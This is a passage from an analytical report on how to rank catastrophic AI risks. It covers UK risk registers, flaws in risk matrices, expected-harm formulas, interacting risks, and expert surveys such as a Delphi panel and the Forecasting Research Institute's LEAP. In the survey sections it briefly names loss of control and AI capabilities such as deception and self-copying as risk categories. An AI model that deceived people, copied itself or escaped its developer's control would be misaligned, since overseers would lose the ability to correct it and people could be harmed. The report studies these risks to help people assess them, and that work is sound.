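A slow onset is a good reason to lower a risk's priority only if people would recognise the harm early and could still reverse it. An assessor can look for an agreed warning sign, such as a sustained fall in workers' share of income, and for an institution with the power to act on it. If neither exists, the extra years may not help much.

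### Acute and chronic risks in the UK

The UK's national register covers only acute risks, which are sudden emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. Chronic risks are continuous problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of these, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI.

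The government estimates the likelihood of acute risks over two years for malicious acts and five years for other acute risks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It considers this kind of scoring less effective for chronic risks, because they are long-lasting and affect many parts of society at once. For chronic risks, it instead describes the evidence for each one, explores possible futures and maps how the risks affect one another.

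A separate list of chronic risks stops slow problems from being overlooked among emergencies, but it makes the two kinds of risk hard to compare. A minister with money for one more programme can't look up whether dependence on AI ranks above or below a flood. The chronic list may also go out of date quickly. The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029, and AI may change a great deal before then.

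Chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely or more serious. The analysis links AI to cyberattacks and to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Officials responsible for an acute risk must therefore show, at each update, how chronic risks such as AI affect it. This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, which already have their own entry in the register of acute risks.

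Sudden loss of control is harder to classify. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The government replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that it treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss of control. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and its accompanying guide still listed AI as a chronic risk.

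An AI system that escaped its developer's control and began causing harm within days would fit the government's definition of an acute risk, and growing dependence on AI would fit its definition of a chronic one. Listing the two risks separately would let emergency planners rehearse for the sudden event while other officials monitored the slow change.

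## Combining the scores into a ranking

To rank scenarios that have separate scores for likelihood, severity and speed, someone has to decide how much each score counts. That decision can change the order as much as the scores themselves. For example, in the invented company that Curtis and Carey use to illustrate their scales, supply chain disruption would do the most damage, a rise in the price of copper is the most likely problem, and a breach of anti-bribery law would take effect fastest.

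### Risk matrices

The most familiar tool is the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The assessor finds the cell where a risk's two ratings meet and reads off its colour. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means managers should watch it and reduce it if they can, and red means they must act. A cautious organisation can colour more cells red.

A matrix's colours need not give likelihood and severity equal weight. In one of Curtis and Carey's examples, a risk with extreme impact (5) and possible likelihood (3) is "very high", while one with moderate impact (3) and frequent likelihood (5) is only "high". Multiplying the ratings would give 15 for both. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to companies developing advanced AI, and suggest favouring severity in a similar way. They would add a "global" level above "catastrophic", so that a global harm of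 middling likelihood could outrank a major harm of the highest likelihood.

Where likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability on that axis instead, with speed as one factor. This avoids invented probabilities, but a vulnerability rating doesn't show how likely an event is. A region might be highly vulnerable to a severe attack that hardly anyone wants to carry out, and the attack would still be placed in the worst corner of the grid.

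### Multiplying the ratings

Many organisations multiply the ratings to get a single score, which runs from 1 to 25 on two five-point scales. Some add a third factor. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways that each part of a product could fail and give each failure a risk priority number. The number is severity times occurrence times detection, each rated from 1 to 10, with a high detection rating for failures that are hard to catch. Suppose a failure that could kill someone is rated 10, 2 and 2, which gives it a priority number of 40. A rattle rated 2, 7 and 7 gets 98, so an engineer working down the list would fix the rattle first.

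Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the severity scale covers both annoyances and safety failures. He also asks whether a hazard is any less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection does reduce the expected harm if someone can then act, for instance by taking a faulty part off the production line. It helps much less when the reaction margin is negative. Everyone notices a blackout immediately, but that doesn't restore the power. A low detection rating could therefore make a fast AI risk look much safer than it is.

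Speed can also be the third factor. The table covers the invented company's twelve most serious risks. Curtis and Carey give the ratings but not their products. The ranks, in brackets, come from the unrounded figures.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Vulnerability | Speed | Impact × likelihood | Impact × likelihood × speed | Impact × vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper price rise | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 4 | 20.2 (1) | 80.8 (1) | 9.9 (9) |
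| Work stoppage | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3 | 19.8 (2) | 59.4 (4) | 18.0 (3) |
| Supply chain disruption | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 | 17.8 (3) | 71.0 (3) | 18.2 (2) |
| Local competitors enter | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1 | 17.6 (4) | 17.6 (9) | 14.0 (5) |
| New substitutes available | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1 | 16.2 (5) | 16.2 (10) | 18.9 (1) |
| Bribery-law (FCPA) violation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5 | 16.0 (6) | 80.0 (2) | 13.2 (7) |
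| Supplier consolidation | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 16.0 (7) | 16.0 (11) | 12.2 (8) |
| Tighter emission standards | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1 | 15.6 (8) | 15.6 (12) | 9.9 (10) |
| Economic downturn | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2 | 14.8 (9) | 29.6 (7) | 14.0 (6) |
| Customer preference shift | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 (10) | 27.1 (8) | 14.4 (4) |
| Cost of capital rise | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3 | 11.6 (11) | 34.8 (6) | 8.4 (11) |
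| Exchange-rate fluctuations | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 4 | 11.1 (12) | 44.3 (5) | 7.3 (12) |

When risks are ranked by impact times likelihood, violating the American anti-bribery law (the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act) comes sixth and exchange-rate fluctuations come last. Also multiplying by speed moves these two risks up to second and fifth, while the arrival of local competitors falls from fourth to ninth.

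Speed has this much influence because its ratings are more spread out. The highest speed rating is five times the lowest, whereas the highest impact rating is 1.8 times the lowest and the highest likelihood rating 1.4 times. The twelve risks happen to have similar scores on the other two measures, so speed matters most without anyone having chosen that. The numbering of the speed levels is also arbitrary. If they ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, four of the twelve risks would have a combined score of zero, however likely or damaging they were.

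Curtis and Carey warn that "the numbers are labels and not suitable for mathematical manipulation". A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2, but it doesn't mean twice as much. The publisher Wolters Kluwer finds the same mistake in British aviation guidance, where the scores make a "remote" and "hazardous" event appear twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. Curtis and Carey still acknowledge that some organisations multiply ratings to get a preliminary ranking, and they list this as an option in their own procedure.

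Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can rank one risk above another when their expected deaths are equal, and the order can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 5, with each likelihood level ten times as probable as the one below and each severity level ten times as deadly. An epidemic scores 3 on both scales, while a cyberattack scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. The cyberattack is a hundred times as likely and a hundredth as deadly, so the two have equal expected deaths. Multiplying the ratings gives the epidemic 9 and the cyberattack 5, so the epidemic ranks first. If the levels are numbered the other way, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest product ranks first, the products are the same but the cyberattack ranks first.

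Some risk matrices number their levels upwards and others number them downwards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices and found that five numbered the levels downwards, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*.

Adding the ratings would give both risks 6 in either direction. This works because adding exponents of ten multiplies the quantities they stand for. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 similarly adds its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, which Krisper describes as logarithmic. But addition is reliable only if every step on every scale represents the same factor. Borderline ratings also remain a problem. Krisper says that lowering one can halve the effort needed to develop a car part.

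### Two passes and a chart

In Curtis and Carey's procedure, managers first rank the risks on one or more criteria, such as impact times likelihood. They then review the order for anything the ranking left out, such as speed of onset, impact on its own, or the gap between the current risk and the level the company will tolerate. The bribery violation would start in sixth place, and managers could move it up because it would happen with little or no warning.

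This stops speed from overwhelming the other scores and lets managers explain each change. However, the final order depends on who does the review, and a risk has to score highly in the first pass to get much attention in the second. The invented company started with 60 risks and took only 12 forward. An AI developer that did the same could leave out a very fast but apparently unlikely risk, so it would be safer to review every risk that is either extremely severe or extremely fast.

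Curtis and Carey plot impact against vulnerability to choose a response, and make the dots larger for risks with a faster onset. They call this a MARCI chart, after the responses suggested by its four corners. Managers should *mitigate* risks with high impact and high vulnerability. If impact is high but vulnerability is low, they should get *assurance* that their preparations work. They can *redeploy* resources from risks that are low on both measures. If impact is low but vulnerability is high, they should measure the *cumulative impact*, since small harms can add up.

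Higher copper prices are the company's top risk by impact times likelihood, but they fall to ninth by impact times vulnerability because the company hedges, using financial contracts to limit its losses. New substitutes for its products rise from fifth to first. Supply chain disruption has a large dot in the "mitigate" corner because it would be severe and sudden, and the company is poorly prepared for it. The chart shows speed but gives it no fixed weight, so two managers using it could disagree about which risk to tackle first.

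### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same colour, and even when the colours differ, the matrix may not show which risk is greater.

The combined scores sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills are rated negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

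A matrix can do worse than guesswork when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Cox demonstrated this with a two-by-two matrix, and *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example in detail. Suppose the dividing lines are at 500 deaths and a 50% likelihood, and that likelihood falls by 10 percentage points for every extra 100 deaths. Risks below both lines are "low", and those above only one are "medium".

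| Deaths | Likelihood | Matrix level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45% | Low | 135 |
| 400 | 35% | Low | 140 |
| 600 | 15% | Medium | 90 |
| 700 | 5% | Medium | 35 |

Every risk rated low here has more expected deaths than every risk rated medium, so using the matrix to choose between a low risk and a medium one would be wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, because small cyberattacks happen constantly and a global catastrophe has never happened. Vatanpour and colleagues add that precautions against the worst hazards tend to strengthen the pattern by making those hazards rarer.

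Better colouring helps, but it makes even the most severe risks green if their likelihood is in the lowest band. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three rules that Cox proposed. Every red risk should have a higher expected harm than every green one. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks with equal expected harm should have the same colour, at least in the red and green cells. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix follows all three rules. It has one red cell where likelihood and severity are both highest, five green cells covering the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band, and three yellow cells.

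Under these rules, everything in the lowest likelihood band is green, even human extinction, because the band extends down to zero. The extinction cell therefore includes a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, which may have a lower expected harm than a common minor accident.

Curtis and Carey's sample scale has a band like this, labelled "rare", for anything that happens once in 100 years or less often. The band covers both a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 1,000,000. For a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people, the first means 10,000 expected deaths a year and the second means one. The forecasting tournaments' estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 would all be "rare", so a matrix with this scale could not separate them.

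An open-ended top severity band has the same effect. In JPT's example, a matrix would treat losses of $20 million and $50 billion alike.

An assessor can fix much of this by giving every band an upper and a lower limit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows numerical bands, such as a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With enough bands, the cell for an improbable extinction could be red without breaking Cox's rules. Two risks in the same cell could still differ up to a hundredfold in expected harm, because one could be up to ten times as likely and ten times as severe as the other.

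### Later evidence for and against matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still ranked the greater risks above the lesser ones, but it put risks that differed by up to a thousandfold in the same "low" category. It reversed the order of risks only when the researchers added artificial data points.

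They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. The test is fairly weak support for using matrices on AI catastrophes, because none of the twelve infections reached the two highest risk categories and the frequencies mostly came from screening blood donors. There are no comparable records for a loss of control.

The oil and gas review was more critical. Thomas and colleagues found that most of the papers had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones. They found that small shifts in the limits of the bands could greatly alter the order of the risks. They also found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

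Many defenders of matrices emphasise communication. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from a matrix, but thinks it promotes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. A matrix could help a group find out that its members disagree about how severe an attack would be, but once they have discussed it, they don't need to use the colours to rank the risks.

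In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that matrices were not always easier to understand than text. A related leaflet, the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, describes a redesigned matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 risk register. People using the redesigned matrix still made many errors. They answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, and guessing would have produced about nine correct answers if every question was a choice between two risks.

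*From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a newer corporate risk management guide commissioned by the same group as Curtis and Carey's, argues that companies often put a lot of work into heat maps and risk lists that do not affect any decision. It calls this "scoring theater". Switching from colours to probabilities would not solve that problem, since managers can ignore a probability just as easily.

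Krisper would replace matrices entirely with estimated ranges and simulations. That seems right for ranking catastrophic risks, though a matrix can still be a reasonable way to display the results if the underlying figures appear beside it.

### Counting the harm that a response could avert

With numerical estimates, an assessor can include speed without giving it points of its own. The following formula is an illustration, not an established standard:

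Expected harm = p × S × (1 − a)

Here p is the probability of the triggering event within the chosen period, S is the harm if nobody responds, and a is the share of that harm that a response would avert. Some existing methods have a factor similar to a, which Krisper calls "control". Krisper notes that many others leave it out because a lower probability or impact can represent the same thing. Keeping a separate makes double counting easier to spot.

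Suppose two risks would each kill 1 million people if nobody responded. The fast one has a 2% probability, and a response would prevent only 10% of the deaths. The slow one has a 4% probability, but there would be time to prevent 70% of the deaths.

- Fast risk: 0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 18,000 expected deaths
- Slow risk: 0.04 × 1,000,000 × 0.3 = 12,000 expected deaths

Without the last factor, the fast risk would have 20,000 expected deaths and the slow risk 40,000, so the slow risk would rank first. With it, the slow risk's rank depends heavily on a, the share of its harm that a response would avert. The next table varies only this share and keeps the fast risk at 18,000 expected deaths.

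| Share of the slow risk's harm averted | Expected deaths from the slow risk | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32,000 | Slow risk |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | Slow risk |
| 0.55 | 18,000 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 12,000 | Fast risk |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | Fast risk |

Nobody can measure *a* directly for a catastrophe that has never happened. One way to estimate it is to multiply the chance that a response would come in time by the share of the harm that a timely response would prevent. For example, an 80% chance of responding in time and a 90% reduction in deaths would give an *a* of about 0.72. The reaction margin helps with the first figure but not the second, because a government could respond in time with a measure that doesn't work.

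Errors in a, the share of harm that a response would avert, matter most when a is high. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the expected deaths by about 6%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 halves them. An assessor who claims that a response would avert nearly all the harm should therefore have strong evidence, such as a realistic exercise.

The formula also does not treat every slow risk as safe. If people would not recognise a gradual loss of control until it was too late, *a* might be only 0.2 even though they had 20 years to act. With the same probability and severity as the slow risk above, this risk would have 32,000 expected deaths and rank well ahead of the fast risk.

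A two-pass ranking could miss these distinctions. If its likelihood bands were divided at powers of ten, such as 1% and 10%, then 2% and 4% would share a band, and managers using speed to break the tie would put the fast risk first. They would still do so if the slow risk had a 9% probability, even though the formula would then give the slow risk 27,000 expected deaths and rank it first.

Using the result to set budgets is seriously dangerous because the slow risk's 12,000 expected deaths assume that somebody carries out the response. If a government closes the response programme because the slow risk ranks second, *a* could fall to zero, which would raise the expected deaths to 40,000. The ranking should therefore also show how many expected deaths the response averts, which is 2,000 for the fast risk and 28,000 for the slow one.

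A single value for S can hide a heavy tail, so the assessor should repeat the calculation at several levels of severity. Faster AI progress could both raise p and lower a, which is a reason to average the results over several takeoff scenarios.

### Risks that affect one another

All of these methods score each risk separately, but one event can make another more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that criminals steal a powerful AI model. The chance of an engineered epidemic is 1% without the theft and 5% with it, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. The theft itself kills nobody and would rank near the bottom by deaths. Yet preventing it would lower the chance of an epidemic from 1.8% to 1%, which would reduce expected deaths by 8,000 if the epidemic would kill 1 million people. Those 8,000 are already included in the epidemic's 18,000 expected deaths, so adding the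 two figures would count them twice.

Curtis and Carey's simplest tool for finding such links is an interaction map. The assessor writes the same list of risks along the top and down the side of a grid, then puts a cross where two risks interact. This is quick, but a cross does not show how strong the link is or which risk affects the other. A correlation matrix replaces the crosses with numbers from historical data, but there is hardly any such data for AI catastrophes. Even where there are records, past relationships may not continue.

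Cross-impact analysis instead relies on experts, who estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change the chances of the others. Software can simulate many possible futures from their answers. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI developers use the method before important decisions, for instance to work out how competitors would react to the release of a new model. They also describe a project in which Kilian and colleagues applied it to the future of AI and found four groups of scenarios, each with different risks. One group had slow progress in a world of protectionist countries, and another had fast, centralised progress that began outside the West.

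The method can take several months, and the number of estimates grows quickly as events are added. Ten events require 90 estimates of how one event affects another, on top of the ten original probabilities. Koessler and Schuett could find no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. They also warn that the simulations concentrate on the most likely futures and may neglect extreme ones, which is a serious drawback for ranking catastrophes. An assessor with limited time could instead use an interaction map to find the few most worrying pairs of events and ask experts only about those.

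Interactions can also reduce risk. Curtis and Carey call risks that offset each other "natural hedges". A small, well-publicised AI accident might lead governments to tighten controls, making a larger one less likely. Assessors who look only for dangerous combinations would overestimate the total risk.

Two disasters that happen together can do more harm than they would separately, because each makes it harder to respond to the other. Suppose an epidemic has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 1 million people with no response. If a normal response averts 70% of those deaths, 300,000 people die, and the epidemic accounts for 6,000 expected deaths. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a long regional blackout coincides with the epidemic, perhaps because attackers exploit the crisis, and that the response then averts only 20% of the deaths, so 800,000 people die. The assessor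 can list an epidemic alone at 1.6% and an epidemic with a blackout at 0.4%. These contribute 4,800 and 3,200 expected deaths, for a total of 8,000 before counting deaths from the blackout itself.

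## What expert surveys rank highest

Most of the examples so far used invented scores. Real scores for catastrophic AI risks come mainly from surveys of experts, and their figures differ enormously. In late 2025, the Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. The two groups answered very different questions, so their figures need explaining before anyone uses them to rank risks.

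### Who took part in the Delphi study

The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer. Of the 826 people it contacted from the database or through nominations, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. Most participants worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine said they worked for frontier AI companies.

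The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The 24 range from biased decisions and toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, each expert spread 100 points across the five severity levels twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations. They could revise their answers in the later rounds. About 79% of the experts finished all three rounds.

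A risk's mean severity is the average of the five levels, weighted by the points each one received. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5, which has a mean of 2.55.

### The five highest risks

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or governments racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

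| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Share of all experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
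| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | Outside the top five |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

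The experts thought mitigations would help with some risks much more than others. They estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by a little under half. The chance from environmental harm starts at 17%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, and falls to 12%, a reduction of less than a third. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another an international treaty. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The reductions are therefore a weak guide to where money would do the most good.

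Participants also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

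### How firm the order is

The top three risks tie at 3.49, only 0.05 above the fifth, false information. If the experts had moved an average of five points from "severe" to "catastrophic" for false information, it would have tied with the top three.

The chances of catastrophe are further apart, but their intervals overlap, and all five include 17.5%. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the experts' answers to see how much the average changes. Overlapping intervals are a poor basis for ranking one risk above another, though they don't prove that the two are equally likely. The intervals also show only how much the average depends on which experts took part. If the whole profession were wrong in the same direction, a narrow interval could still be far from the truth.

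The top five also depends on the measure. When the risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information drops out of the top five, below environmental harm and misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), which are both at about 17%. When all the experts picked their three main concerns from the full list, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality joined the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

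Three risks rank high on every measure: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. All three are in the top five for both mean severity and concern, and all stay above 10% with mitigations. The study provides much stronger support for treating these three as a leading group than for ranking them within it.

Even then, they may not be three separate problems. The first two overlap in cases such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Competitive dynamics is even harder to separate from the other risks, because racing causes harm by making other disasters more likely. One participant raised their scores for it after deciding that corner-cutting could lead to quite severe harms. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI a low score, reasoning that other categories already covered its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but a ranking that mixes them will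 place a cause higher if its raters counted all the harms it might lead to.

The choice of experts could also push the figures up. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do, and that those who specialise in a particular danger may worry about that one most. They also acknowledge that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that the participants had no track record as forecasters.

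### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The rubric put more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss and several intangible harms at the same level. The choice of criterion matters a great deal, because some participants thought AI had already caused enough financial damage to qualify. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI were already far past a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year, and another said the same about scams. The $20 billion figure would make sense if the experts divided $100 billion by the five years of the survey.

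Another participant calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic threshold, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Nobody had told the experts whether to subtract the benefits of AI or the harm that would have happened without it.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome in the study as "an event" large enough to qualify, which would probably lead readers to picture a single disaster. But according to MIT FutureTech, the study asked experts how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years, so thousands of small frauds could add up to a catastrophe.

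Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is $100 billion of scattered losses, which might call for officials to improve fraud prevention rather than impose emergency limits on AI. The published averages don't show which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

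The averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts give a risk a 1% chance of catastrophe and a tenth gives it 60%, the mean is 6.9%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that AI welfare risk, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, would not materialise. The panel's mean chance of catastrophe from this risk was still at least 5%, though many participants found the AI welfare category confusing and the rubric had no column for harm to AI systems.

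Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They use 10% as a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the rubric could move some risks above or below it.

### What happens if the 24 risks are independent

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe. They warn against inferring that the chance is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

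The lowest probabilities that fit the results are 10% for each of 18 risks and 5% for each of the other six. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 catastrophes for five years is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one is about 89%. Even with mitigations, the chance would be 78%, assuming 10% for each of five risks and 5% for each of the other 19.

Now suppose the risks share a cause. There is a 25% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the six has a 20% chance. If it doesn't, none of them causes one. Each risk alone still has a 10% or 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only 25%.

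On average, 2.1 risks reach the catastrophic level whether the risks are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, at least one would very likely reach that level, but usually only a few would. If they share a cause, there is a three-in-four chance that none would and a one-in-four chance that about eight would together.

The risks are probably highly dependent on one another, because rapid progress in AI could make most of them worse at once and one disaster could set off others. The categories also overlap, so a single epidemic could count two or three times. A disaster could also make others less likely, for example by leading governments to restrict AI. However the risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which the panel put at 21.5%.

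Anyone who accepts all 24 figures must therefore believe either that some AI catastrophe by 2030 is close to certain or that the risks are closely connected. Near-certainty would not be very surprising if $100 billion of accumulated fraud counts as a catastrophe. For disasters that kill a million people, it is much more plausible that the risks are connected, which makes a list of 24 separate priorities rather misleading. A government that worked through the list one entry at a time might fail to address a shared cause of many of the risks.

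Different experts rated different risks, and perhaps none of them would accept all 24 averages, so the check doesn't show that any individual expert was inconsistent.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, is surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered major risks.

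The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The Delphi category closest to infrastructure errors, AI systems that fail to perform reliably, isn't among that study's top five. The difference in thresholds may explain this, since a failed control system could easily kill 50 people but would hardly ever kill a million.

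A second question set a far higher threshold, requiring more than a tenth of the people alive at the start to die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe that AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
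|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Their median estimate was 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Some respondents doubted a death toll this high was realistic, arguing that smaller disasters would lead governments to act first.

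Getting a single probability from the table would also require estimating how likely each scenario is. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had presented forecasts of how other panellists would vote as though they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

Two further questions cover risks that a death toll would miss. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming a particular speed of progress, the experts expected hardly any change. They also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

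The cybercrime forecasts help to explain the Delphi results. Even in the slow scenario, the experts expected reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 and more each year after that, which would total more than $125 billion by the end of 2030. Only part of this would be due to AI, but the FBI's figures leave out crimes not reported to it. An expert who added up losses in this way could reasonably think that AI-enabled cybercrime would cause over $100 billion in losses by 2030 without any one dramatic attack.

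### An earlier tournament

The Institute had already asked about catastrophes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written jointly with the Institute. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accurate predictions.

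The estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 that Saeri and colleagues compare with their own come from this tournament and a later project. The later project, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, involved 22 forecasters and experts who already disagreed about how dangerous AI would be in the next century. Neither set of estimates is a good guide to the risk today, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the later project's participants were not representative of any wider group. In LEAP, the 2026 figure for slow progress falls within the earlier range, while the figure for rapid progress is about three times the top of that range.

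### Why the results differ

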